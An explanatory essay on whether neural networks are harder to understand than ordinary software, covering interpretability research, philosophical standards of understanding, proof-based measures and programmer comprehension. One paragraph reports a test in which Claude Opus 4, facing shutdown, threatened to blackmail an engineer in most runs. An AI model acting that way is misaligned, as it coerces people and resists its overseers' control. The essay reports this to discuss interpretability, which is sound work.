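# Are neural networks harder to understand than ordinary software? The arguments and the comparison with quantum physics

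## Programs, neural networks and the claim that only one can be understood

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set during training, and only slightly on instructions that people write. Neural networks run today's chatbots, translation systems and image generators. People write ordinary software, such as a web browser or a payroll system, line by line in a programming language. Many researchers, including some who build the largest networks, believe that this difference affects how well anyone can understand the two kinds of program. The people who wrote a payroll system decided what each part should do and can therefore explain it, whereas nobody made the corresponding decisions about the inside of a network.

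The press has come to state this idea with more certainty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) called it indisputable that the companies behind large language models, the networks that produce text in chatbots, "don't know exactly why or how they work". People dispute this, and much of the disagreement arises because the sentence combines several claims, some plainly true and others very bold.

### One task, written and trained

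Suppose an office wants a program to sort junk mail from real mail. A programmer might write a rule that marks a message as spam if it contains the words "free money" and the sender is not in the address book. Anyone who reads the rule can tell what it will do with a new message. If it wrongly marks a message from a new client who used the words "free money" in a joke, the reader can find the condition that caused the mistake and change it.

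The other method starts from examples. The office collects ten thousand messages that its staff have already sorted, and the programmer writes only a formula with adjustable numbers in it. In the smallest version the formula takes three inputs: x₁ is 1 if the message contains "free" and 0 if not, x₂ does the same for "meeting", and x₃ is 1 if the address book lists the sender. The program computes

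z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and treats p as the probability that the message is spam. The adjustable numbers are the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the constant b. They start at arbitrary values, for instance 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0. Now a message arrives from a stranger with the word "free" in it. Here z is 0.1 and p is about 0.52, little better than a coin toss. The staff had marked this message as spam, so the right answer was 1. An optimiser, itself a short piece of ordinary software, moves each weight in proportion to the error: wᵢ becomes wᵢ + η(y − p)xᵢ, where y is the right answer and η sets the size of the step. (The constant b moves in the same way, as if its input were always 1.) With η at 0.5, the weight for "free" rises to about 0.34 and b to about 0.24. The other two stay where they were, because their inputs were 0, and the same message now scores 0.64. The optimiser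 goes through the ten thousand messages again and again until the errors stop falling. Researchers call this procedure gradient descent. At no point did anybody choose the number 0.34.

A filter this small is still easy to read. If training gives the word "free" a large positive weight and known senders a large negative one, anyone can see what the filter relies on. The usual slogans obscure the fact that training alone does not make a program impossible to understand.

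The formula becomes harder to understand as it grows and gains layers. A larger version might take ten thousand words as input and have a middle layer of 500 units between input and output. Each unit adds up all the inputs using its own weights, replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the result on. The filter now has about five million weights. The word "free" may raise unit 212, which counts as evidence against spam, and also unit 37, which counts as evidence for it. How much either unit matters depends on how the other words in the message affect them both. Such a filter may well catch more spam than the hand-written rule, but when it makes a mistake, there is no line that someone can correct.

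Language models are made in the same way, on a far larger scale. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), researchers start with random values for billions or even trillions of parameters, or adjustable numbers. The network then guesses the next word of a text trillions of times, and after each guess a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely.

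### What people know about a network and what they do not

Each unit in the middle row is called a neuron, and its activation is a simple function of its weighted inputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every message, while the network computes new activations for each one. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likened the weights to the binary code of a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. To understand an instruction, a person has to know what is in the memory it works on, so researchers study weights and activations together.

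A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph. Networks often represent features as directions in the space of activations. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example from early work on image networks, where a car detector combines signals from wheel detectors lower in the picture with other visual evidence.

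Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations carried out inside it. Older methods explain less. A saliency map, for instance, shows which part of a photograph led a network to answer "dog", but Olah objected that this leaves the algorithm unknown. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, similarly distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from attribution methods, which measure the influence of each input without describing internal structure, and from concept-based methods, which work from the top down by probing a network for high-level concepts. Olah prefers to work from the bottom up and find out what the network contains.

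Researchers often found untidy structure at the lowest level of these networks. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Network superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Nick Cammarata now denies, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), that superposition explains the best-known examples.

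The line between what people do and don't know about neural networks is fairly sharp, and the blogger SE Gyges draws it well in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* People fully know the architecture, which is a stack of matrices. They know gradient descent and the objective, which is the score that training is meant to improve. Somebody had to write all of these as code to make the network. People can also look up every weight and record every arithmetic step from input to output. Quanta compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* (2026), Bau, who studies the insides of networks at Northeastern University, calls it "an embarrassment of data". He says a neuroscientist can need five years to study a handful of mouse neurons, while a computer scientist can look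 at billions of signals in a few minutes.

People mostly do not know why those numbers produce that behaviour. Gyges had a language model write a poem about bees. The process is not hidden in the ordinary sense, since anyone who repeated the arithmetic with the same random choices would get the same poem. Gyges also knows that the training data contained poems and text about bees, including poems about them. Yet Gyges cannot say how the matrices produced the poem, and nobody could have predicted what the model would write by reading the training code. People generally have to run a network to learn what it will do with a new request.

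### "Grown, not built"

The usual analogy for the contrast is gardening. "We don't program, we don't make them, we grow them", Olah said in the 2024 conversation. He described the architecture as a scaffold and the objective as a light, with circuits growing along the scaffold towards the light. The following year Amodei credited him with the wording "grown more than they are built" and extended the comparison. A developer picks the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species, the water, the sunlight and the trellis, but neither picks the detailed form that results. A character in a video game, by contrast, speaks a line because a person programmed it in. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard made the same point to Quanta, saying that a person can water and weed a tomato plant without any idea of how it works. In October 2026 the policy writer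 Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, called the phrase about models being grown a truism and added that it really was true.

Nobody designed the internal mechanisms of a language model, and no one in the debate disputes this. The slogan infers that people will therefore struggle to explain those mechanisms. That inference needs its own support, because botanists can explain a good deal about tomato plants, whose internal mechanisms nobody designed either. Amodei's own examples weaken the inference further. He lists economies, snowflakes, human brain development and cellular automata among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, which a person can write in a few lines. It therefore belongs with ordinary software, yet its behaviour can be very hard to predict.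 Amodei also calls the present ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Ball accepts the slogan but rejects this claim, pointing out that steam engines ran before anyone could explain them.

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, describe a neural network as an "undocumented system built by an inhuman optimizer". They contrast it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have said of any number inside it, "This number means the following thing, and nothing else, and we know that," and could have predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. They estimate that research on neural networks has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, though they admit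 they did not calculate the figure.

Language models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which number was bigger and examined which of its activations were strong, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the strongest were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but added that the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

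The case supports what he and Soares say about the effort involved. But people also found, named and removed the cause of a network's mistake, as a programmer does with a bug. Deep Blue is also an especially favourable example of ordinary software, because its own builders were available to explain it. A program that hundreds of people have patched over thirty years might be harder to explain.

### The reply that nothing is hidden

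Some writers deny that neural networks are mysterious. Robin K. Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, wrote in 2023 on the blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that "we know exactly how deep learning works" and that a network is a white box. Hill was answering Matt Welsh, who had claimed in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work.

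Hill uses the example of a network that recognises dogs. People are puzzled because no part of it seems to stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, but Hill questions why any part should. People themselves may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of the head without being able to say so. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those in a network. In Hill's view, the working program contains all the connections, and only the attempt to force them into familiar concepts fails.

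Hill is right about the arithmetic, and right that a network's categories need not match ours. But Hill's reply doesn't answer Welsh's point, because "how deep learning works" refers to the procedure and Welsh was talking about the trained result. Hill also calls the search for meaningful parts misguided, which is a prediction about what researchers will find. The wheel and car detectors Amodei describes, which date from before 2020, are already evidence against that prediction for image networks.

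In *The Black Box Myth*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) criticises press reports like the one in Axios, which described models as black boxes after a test by Anthropic. The testers had asked the model Claude Opus 4 to play an assistant at a fictional company, and had given it emails implying that an engineer planned to shut it down and was cheating on his spouse. The model produced a blackmail threat in 84 per cent of the runs. Salvaggio replies that "we know how LLMs work". He argues that the prompt left only two outcomes, blackmail or acceptance of the shutdown, and that the model continued the text according to statistical patterns, as it would with any story.

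In the same essay, Salvaggio grants nearly everything that Amodei claims. He says that how training draws particular correlations out of its data "remains opaque", and that Amodei is accurate if he means the inner workings of connected neurons. Salvaggio objects mainly to how the mystery is used to make the product look sublime and to draw attention away from things companies could publish, such as the training data and the standing instructions placed before a user's text. That complaint is reasonable whatever the state of interpretability. His account also explains why blackmail was a likely continuation, but not why the rate was 84 per cent rather than 20, or which change inside the network would have lowered it.

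### The black box that investors declared solved

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the British Parliament, that AI models were no longer black boxes. The firm wrote that advocates of safety guidelines described them that way, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", which ensured the integrity of open-source models. It did not say which advancements it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares recount the episode and list Yann LeCun (then head of AI research at Meta), the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack among the statement's signatories. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, made the same claim at a US Senate forum.

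Researchers who work on the problem were astonished. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote that almost anyone in machine learning should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado conceded under pressure that it was untrue. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he had not proofread what he signed and did not care much about the issue. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has written to either government to correct it.

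The false sentence supported an argument about openly published models, where people could easily confuse openness with understanding. A company that publishes a model's weights lets outsiders read the numbers its own staff could already read. The staff had no explanation of those numbers, so outsiders cannot get one from the published weights alone.

### Three claims in one sentence

"We do not understand neural networks" can mean that they are currently harder to understand than ordinary software, that they are inherently harder to understand, or that nobody will ever understand them.

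Taken as a claim about today, the sentence describes the limits of present tools, which let people explain much less of what a large network does than of what a typical program does. Few researchers deny this. Leo Gao of OpenAI said so in 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, had told Wired the same in 2019, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka. But this could change. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability has about 0.1 per cent as many people and 0.01 per cent as much money as work on making AI more capable, so networks may be poorly understood partly because so little effort has gone into understanding them. Amodei is alarmed, but would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years of his 2025 essay. Cammarata thinks that people can already make sense of most neurons in current models.

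If networks are harder to understand in kind, the gap comes from what they are, and better tools would narrow it but never close it. People who hold this view may point out that networks are produced by training, or that they have no design one could look up. Gyges points instead to the number of things that act at once. Each word of a poem depends on every word of the request, all the earlier words of the poem and the exact values of millions or billions of weights. Gyges calls this a problem of scale. Taken strictly, that would make it a difference of degree, and a fair test would compare a large network with a large program rather than with the five lines of Python.

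The claim that nobody will ever understand neural networks can only be about large networks that do difficult things, since people can understand the spam filter with three inputs. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, made the claim in October 2024 at a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute. Xataka reports that he doubted, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what goes on inside neural networks, although they might find interesting clues. The reported remark does not include those reasons, so it is only an expert's judgement. Gyges suggests one possible reason, that a system with nothing wasted in it may have no explanation shorter than itself. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) reports that the field's successes are multiplying fast, even as its researchers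 meet with responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

In the same remarks, Bengio said he placed his hope in systems that reach answers in ways people can break down into interpretable parts. His later work goes in that direction. He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, about a network that estimates how probable a statement is given the evidence. Its developers would avoid reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, and use a training process that comes with guarantees of honesty. This plan would make sense whether he thinks people will never understand the inside of a network or will only come to understand it too slowly, so the plan alone doesn't show which he now believes.

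## What counts as understanding a system

Hill and Welsh could agree on every fact about a neural network and still disagree about whether anyone understands it, because Hill counts knowing the procedure as understanding and Welsh does not. Philosophers, engineers and interpretability researchers use several standards of understanding, and a person can meet one for a given system while failing another. Two programs show how much the choice of standard matters: insertion sort, which first-year students learn to write, and Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that ranked 9.11 higher than 9.9.

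### A sorting program and a language model

Insertion sort puts a list of numbers in order. It places the second number before or after the first, then slides the third left past any larger numbers, and does the same with each remaining number.

Being able to predict what a system does is a weak standard for understanding it. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water without knowing that the moon causes tides. Similarly, people who have never seen Llama's code can predict its broad behaviour quite easily, for example that a question in French will usually get an answer in French. Nobody can predict the exact wording of its reply to a new request without running the model.

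Controlling a system takes a different ability. A programmer can make insertion sort order items from largest to smallest by reversing one comparison. People control language models crudely, by writing instructions or training them further, and occasionally precisely, as when researchers at Transluce suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses. But control doesn't require much insight either, since farmers bred cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes.

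Insertion sort can take longer to check step by step than Llama, but that doesn't mean programmers understand Llama better. To sort a shuffled list of a million numbers, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons, and a person checking one per second would need nearly 8,000 years. Llama has eight billion weights and performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each word, or piece of a word, that it processes. The same person could check the arithmetic for one word in about 500 years. Programmers can ignore nearly all of insertion sort's comparisons because they know that after each round, the numbers handled so far are in order. Anyone who sees why a single round preserves this order understands all the rounds.

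The sentence works because it is part of an account of the mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. They point out that someone could write out a language model as one giant mathematical function, complete in every detail, and that this would be useless for explaining what the model did in a particular context. Answering a question about causes by saying that a model multiplies matrices or predicts the next word only describes the behaviour again. By this standard, researchers understand only parts of Llama, while programmers understand insertion sort completely.

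Someone may also know what a system is for. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr treated this as a level of analysis separate from the algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out. The purpose of insertion sort is clear from its name. Llama's developers trained it to predict text and then to give helpful replies, but those aims don't show what any part of it is for. They also rule out very little, since a false answer continues a text as well as a true one.

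Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a subtler standard in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005). They call a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Programmers can likewise see that insertion sort will take little time on a nearly sorted list, and that doubling the length of a list will roughly quadruple the time.

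De Regt and Dieks apply their criterion to theories, and whether a theory meets it depends on the skills of the people who use it. Philosophers disagree about whether quantum mechanics does. Whether Llama counts as understood by this criterion therefore depends on which theory of it someone has in mind. The theory that Llama imitates human writing makes it obvious, for instance, that it will make fewer mistakes about London than about a village of fifty people, but gives no reason to expect that Bible verses will interfere with decimals.

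### Opaque to whom?

Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition of epistemic opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, those that matter for knowing what it does and why. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process and a person. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that many people use the word more loosely, sometimes for a property of an AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans who face it.

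Humphreys's definition depends mostly on the word "relevant". Sorting a million numbers is essentially opaque to human beings if every comparison is relevant, because following them all would take 8,000 years. But if only the rule and the reason it works are relevant, a student can learn everything that matters in an afternoon. So people who argue that networks are inherently opaque can't rely on the number of weights. They have to show that too many of the steps matter separately and can't be summarized in a sentence, as the steps of the sort can.

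In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm that the whole program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing how the program actually ran on particular hardware with particular data. A programmer who has read the code for insertion sort knows the algorithm and can point to the line that moves a number left, but usually has no record of a particular run, during which a faulty memory chip may have changed a number.

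Anyone with Llama's weights and a suitable computer can record every activation in a run. The code is readable too, but it only specifies how to multiply the matrices, and nobody can say in general which weights carry out which step of whatever algorithm training produced. People know even less about the algorithm itself. Creel thinks people should look for the kind of transparency their task requires. An auditor who asks why a program refused a loan needs a record of the run, which is available in more detail for a network than for most office software. A regulator who wants to know how the program will treat next year's applicants needs to understand its algorithm.

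### The lookup table and the pocket calculator

Suppose someone needs to find the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63, and makes a table of every possible input and its answer instead of writing an algorithm. The table has 64⁴ rows, about 16.8 million. A person can trace any answer in one step, predict it by reading the row, and change it by editing the row. But a clerk who knew only how to find rows couldn't explain why the row for 5, 20, 62 and 63 contains 63. The clerk doesn't know that the answer is always the largest number in the list. That short rule replaces the whole table and also works for lists of five numbers.

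Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) say in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that describing part of a neural network by running it on every input amounts to a "null interpretation", which provides no understanding of how that part works inside.

However, a telephone directory is also a lookup table, and nobody expects a hidden rule that explains its numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, allows for such cases in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided that no better explanation exists. The table of largest numbers doesn't meet this standard because a better explanation exists.

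Llama can't be a table of this kind. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 words and pieces of words, so a table of every request just ten pieces long would need around 10⁵¹ rows, and eight billion weights could not hold that many independent entries. The weights are already a far shorter description than the table, but this doesn't show whether a description much shorter than the weights exists.

The pocket calculator is a hard case of the opposite kind. A shopkeeper who knows nothing of its circuits can predict that 19 × 21 will come out near 400 and would notice that an answer of 3,990 was wrong. She knows what the calculator is for and can make it do what she wants, but she can't trace its steps or name a mechanism. Strictly, she understands multiplication rather than the calculator. The difference appears when she types 1 ÷ 3 × 3 and a cheap model shows 0.9999999. Arithmetic can't explain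 that answer, which occurs because the calculator stores a limited number of digits.

Someone who doesn't understand how a calculator works can still rely on it, because there is an exact standard for a right answer and engineers know the circuits. People who ask a language model general questions often have no such standard, and they can't find an engineer who knows the mechanism. Those who compare chatbots with other everyday devices that people use without understanding tend to leave out these differences.

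### What interpretability researchers ask of an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers want to understand neural networks the way the calculator's engineers understand the calculator. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability.

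The explanation must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger product around it. That product may pick words at random using the network's probabilities, search the web or combine several models. The explanation must be ontic, meaning that the things it refers to really exist. It must be causal-mechanistic, giving every step from cause to effect. It must also be falsifiable, so that a test could show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate the ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions with everyday explanations. "The cube is heavy because it is made up of tungsten atoms" refers only to real things but skips the steps. Saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk gives every step, but the aether does not exist.

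Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish between an explanation that matches only a network's final answers and one that also matches the activations at each layer. Only the second can be what they call explanatorily faithful. For example, insertion sort and merge sort, which splits a list in half and sorts each half, give the same output for every list, so someone who mistook one for the other would predict every output correctly but be wrong about the mechanism.

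The ontic condition is the hardest to defend. Activations certainly exist, but researchers posit features to make sense of them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that there may be no test for whether a feature is real. They borrow part of an answer from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who holds that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and altering the pattern can make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. Carrying information would not be enough by itself. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond, where someone could work out the word from the ripples even though the pond does not use that information.

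For the rest of their case, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on an old argument for believing that the things scientific theories describe are real. The argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous, is that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. The two argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions, it probably describes what is there. But nineteenth-century physicists made successful predictions about light with theories that relied on the aether, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi use as their example of something unreal.

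Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a case in interpretability where two groups of researchers analysed the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but described contradictory mechanisms. At least one explanation must have been wrong despite its success. Researchers could perhaps drop the word "ontic" without losing much, since they can only test prediction or intervention.

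Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's point that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". An explanation precise enough for steering a chatbot may be too rough for guaranteeing its safety. This suggests stating an explanation's precision as a number.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Someone who understands a program should be able to show that it works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to measure understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This is the same task as the lookup table above. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

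Each network has a single layer, and the researchers worked out how it does the task. It gives every number in the list a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and combines the numbers according to their shares. The score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so a number gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times the share of a number one smaller. In the list 5, 20, 62, 63, the largest number receives about 77 per cent and 62 gets nearly all the rest. A second part of the network then copies the numbers, raising each one's chance of being the answer in proportion to its share, so the network answers 63. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in eight thousand consists entirely of such numbers.

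Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. These are averages over the 151 networks:

| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
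| Separates the network's paths and checks only simplified lists | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers together, assuming the worst of them | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that this kind of network answers correctly on a list if it answers correctly on every simplified version of that list with at most three different numbers. The shortest proof in the table also uses the discovery that scores depend almost entirely on size. The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The remaining 29.8 per cent in the last row are lists for which the short proof does not guarantee a correct answer.

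A short proof is evidence of understanding only if its guarantee is also tight, since anyone can prove in one line that a network is right at least 0 per cent of the time. To check that understanding was what made short proofs with tight guarantees possible, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers a person would still have to look up to describe the network fully, after granting the proof's assumptions. The proof that runs the network on every list leaves about a billion, one for each of 64 possible answers on each of 16.8 million lists. The second proof leaves about 16,000 and the third about 8,000. They also found that proofs of the same length gave tighter guarantees for networks that matched the idealised description more closely.

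A proof shorter than a page guarantees that insertion sort is 100 per cent accurate on lists of any length. The transformer solves an easier problem, on lists of exactly four small numbers, but a proof that uses nearly everything the researchers know about the model guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy.

The method may account for some of that gap. The scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is close to a very simple matrix plus a small error. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors reinforced one another in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors do not build up that way in the real network, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this.

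A poor guarantee can therefore mean either that people have not understood the network, or that they have and the rest is noise. In one pair of proofs, a cruder way of bounding the error in a nearly irrelevant part of the network cut the guarantee from 63.3 per cent to about 0.0003 per cent. It would be strange to say that understanding had fallen by the same factor. Gross and colleagues also admit that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

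### After the first proofs

The transformers in that experiment lacked a component that language models have, the layers of neurons between the stages of attention. Yip and colleagues took on such a layer in networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what went into the layer and what came out, or had checked it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so that the layer as a whole approximates an integral:

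∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, from −π to π. The numbers to add are a and b, c is a candidate answer, k is one of the few frequencies the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. This account made it possible to bound the layer's error without running all the inputs, in time proportional to the number of weights. The interpretation also held up in another 150 transformers.

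Proofs have also given researchers a reason other than taste to prefer one of the contradictory explanations that troubled Ayonrinde and Jaburi. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that, for that family of tasks, Wilson Wu and colleagues showed that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length.

People had to write all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* offers a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A crosscoder does this for many layers at once. In principle, the same procedure can turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

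The researchers tried it on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They obtained meaningful guarantees for individual layers of neurons but none for the whole model, because features interact and the proof has to cover the worst case. Their proof treats one feature as dominant at each neuron, but in an ordinary crosscoder that feature accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Llama is about 240 times the size of the story-writing model.

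ARC, which funded the original project, thinks proofs will never work for large networks because the standard is too strict. A proof must allow for every way the parts could interact, including ways that make no difference in practice, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although anyone who treats the digits as random would guess that they are. ARC proposes reasoning about networks in the same way, by assuming there is no further structure until somebody finds some. For the networks that pick the largest number, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were.

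ARC measures such explanations in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. There are 256 possible inputs, so without any explanation the result carries 256 bits of surprise. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits. A full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Stating this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

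With this method, a researcher no longer has to treat harmless noise as a failure of understanding. But undiscovered structure, such as a backdoor hidden in the network, can overturn the conclusion. People who want to rule out rare and dangerous behaviour worry about such structure.

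## What programs have that networks lack: design, names and modules

Insertion sort can be proved correct in less than a page because its inventor had a reason for each step, and the proof repeats those reasons. Nobody had a reason for the individual weights of the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, so the researchers had to find some structure in the weights before they could prove much. Many people think this contrast is a difference in kind, and that networks must therefore be harder to understand whatever tools people build. They argue that a programmer intends each part of a program to do something, names variables after what they stand for, and divides the work into modules that a reader can study one at a time, while a trained network has no such intentions, names or modules.

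A single line from a payroll program is enough to make trouble for this argument. Suppose a company pays £20 an hour, and half as much again for hours beyond forty:

pay = 20 × hours + 10 × max(0, hours − 40)

Under the formula pay = 20 × hours + 10 × max(0, hours − 40), someone who works 45 hours earns £950. A clerk can follow it because the words "hours" and "pay" connect it to a timesheet. The formula is also a neural network. The term max(0, hours − 40) is a neuron like those in the larger spam filter, with one input of weight 1 and a constant of −40. Its activation reaches the output with a weight of 10, and the hours also reach the output directly, with a weight of 20. Written as the list 1, −40, 10, 20, the same calculation has no names, and a stranger would have to work out that it concerns overtime. An optimiser given a thousand payslips might arrive at nearly the same four numbers,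 and they would be just as easy to read even though nobody had designed them.

So a network can have a designer, a program can lose its names, and a very small trained network can be easy to understand. To find out how much design, names and modules help us understand a program, we have to look at programs of realistic size.

### The theory in the programmers' heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important part of a program's design is in the minds of its programmers rather than in the program. He called this knowledge a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people who have a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a payroll system, for example, know which part of office life each piece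 of code deals with, why the code is as it is, and where to add a new rule about bank holidays. Naur held that nobody can write this knowledge down in full, because placing the new rule well requires seeing that it resembles something the system already does, and no list of criteria captures such resemblances.

He relied on two cases. In one, a group of programmers had written a compiler, which translates code written by people into machine instructions. Another group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original group. Even so, on several major points they proposed patches that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length and that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers spotted these problems at once and suggested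 simple solutions within the existing structure. Other people later took over the new compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years, and they relied almost entirely on what they already knew about it and on the annotated code. The customers' programmers had the documentation and full guidance, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

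In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from the documents alone. Two anecdotes are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, and Naur softened it by adding that a revival is costly and may produce a theory unlike the original. A new theory that lets people explain and modify the program would still count as understanding by most of the standards discussed earlier.

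But his cases do weaken the premise about design. A bank that runs forty-year-old software whose programmers have all retired has a text and no theory, much like the owner of a neural network. Those programmers had reasons for what they wrote, though, so newcomers can expect to find traces of those reasons in the code, while researchers who study a network can't assume it contains anything similar.

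Professional programmers spend much of their time trying to understand programs. *Measuring program comprehension*, by Xia, Bao and colleagues, studied professionals at work, including what they did outside their programming tools. According to *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), the 78 participants came from two IT companies in China and spent about 58 per cent of their time on comprehension. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) notes that the share was significantly smaller for senior developers than for juniors. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) notes that hard data on the question are scarce and adds measurements of 34 changes to programs, in which comprehension took a median of half the time, though the share varied widely.

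These percentages show that understanding software takes work even when people wrote every line, but not that people fail to understand it. Developers may spend so long reading because it works, and they usually end up knowing enough to change the program.

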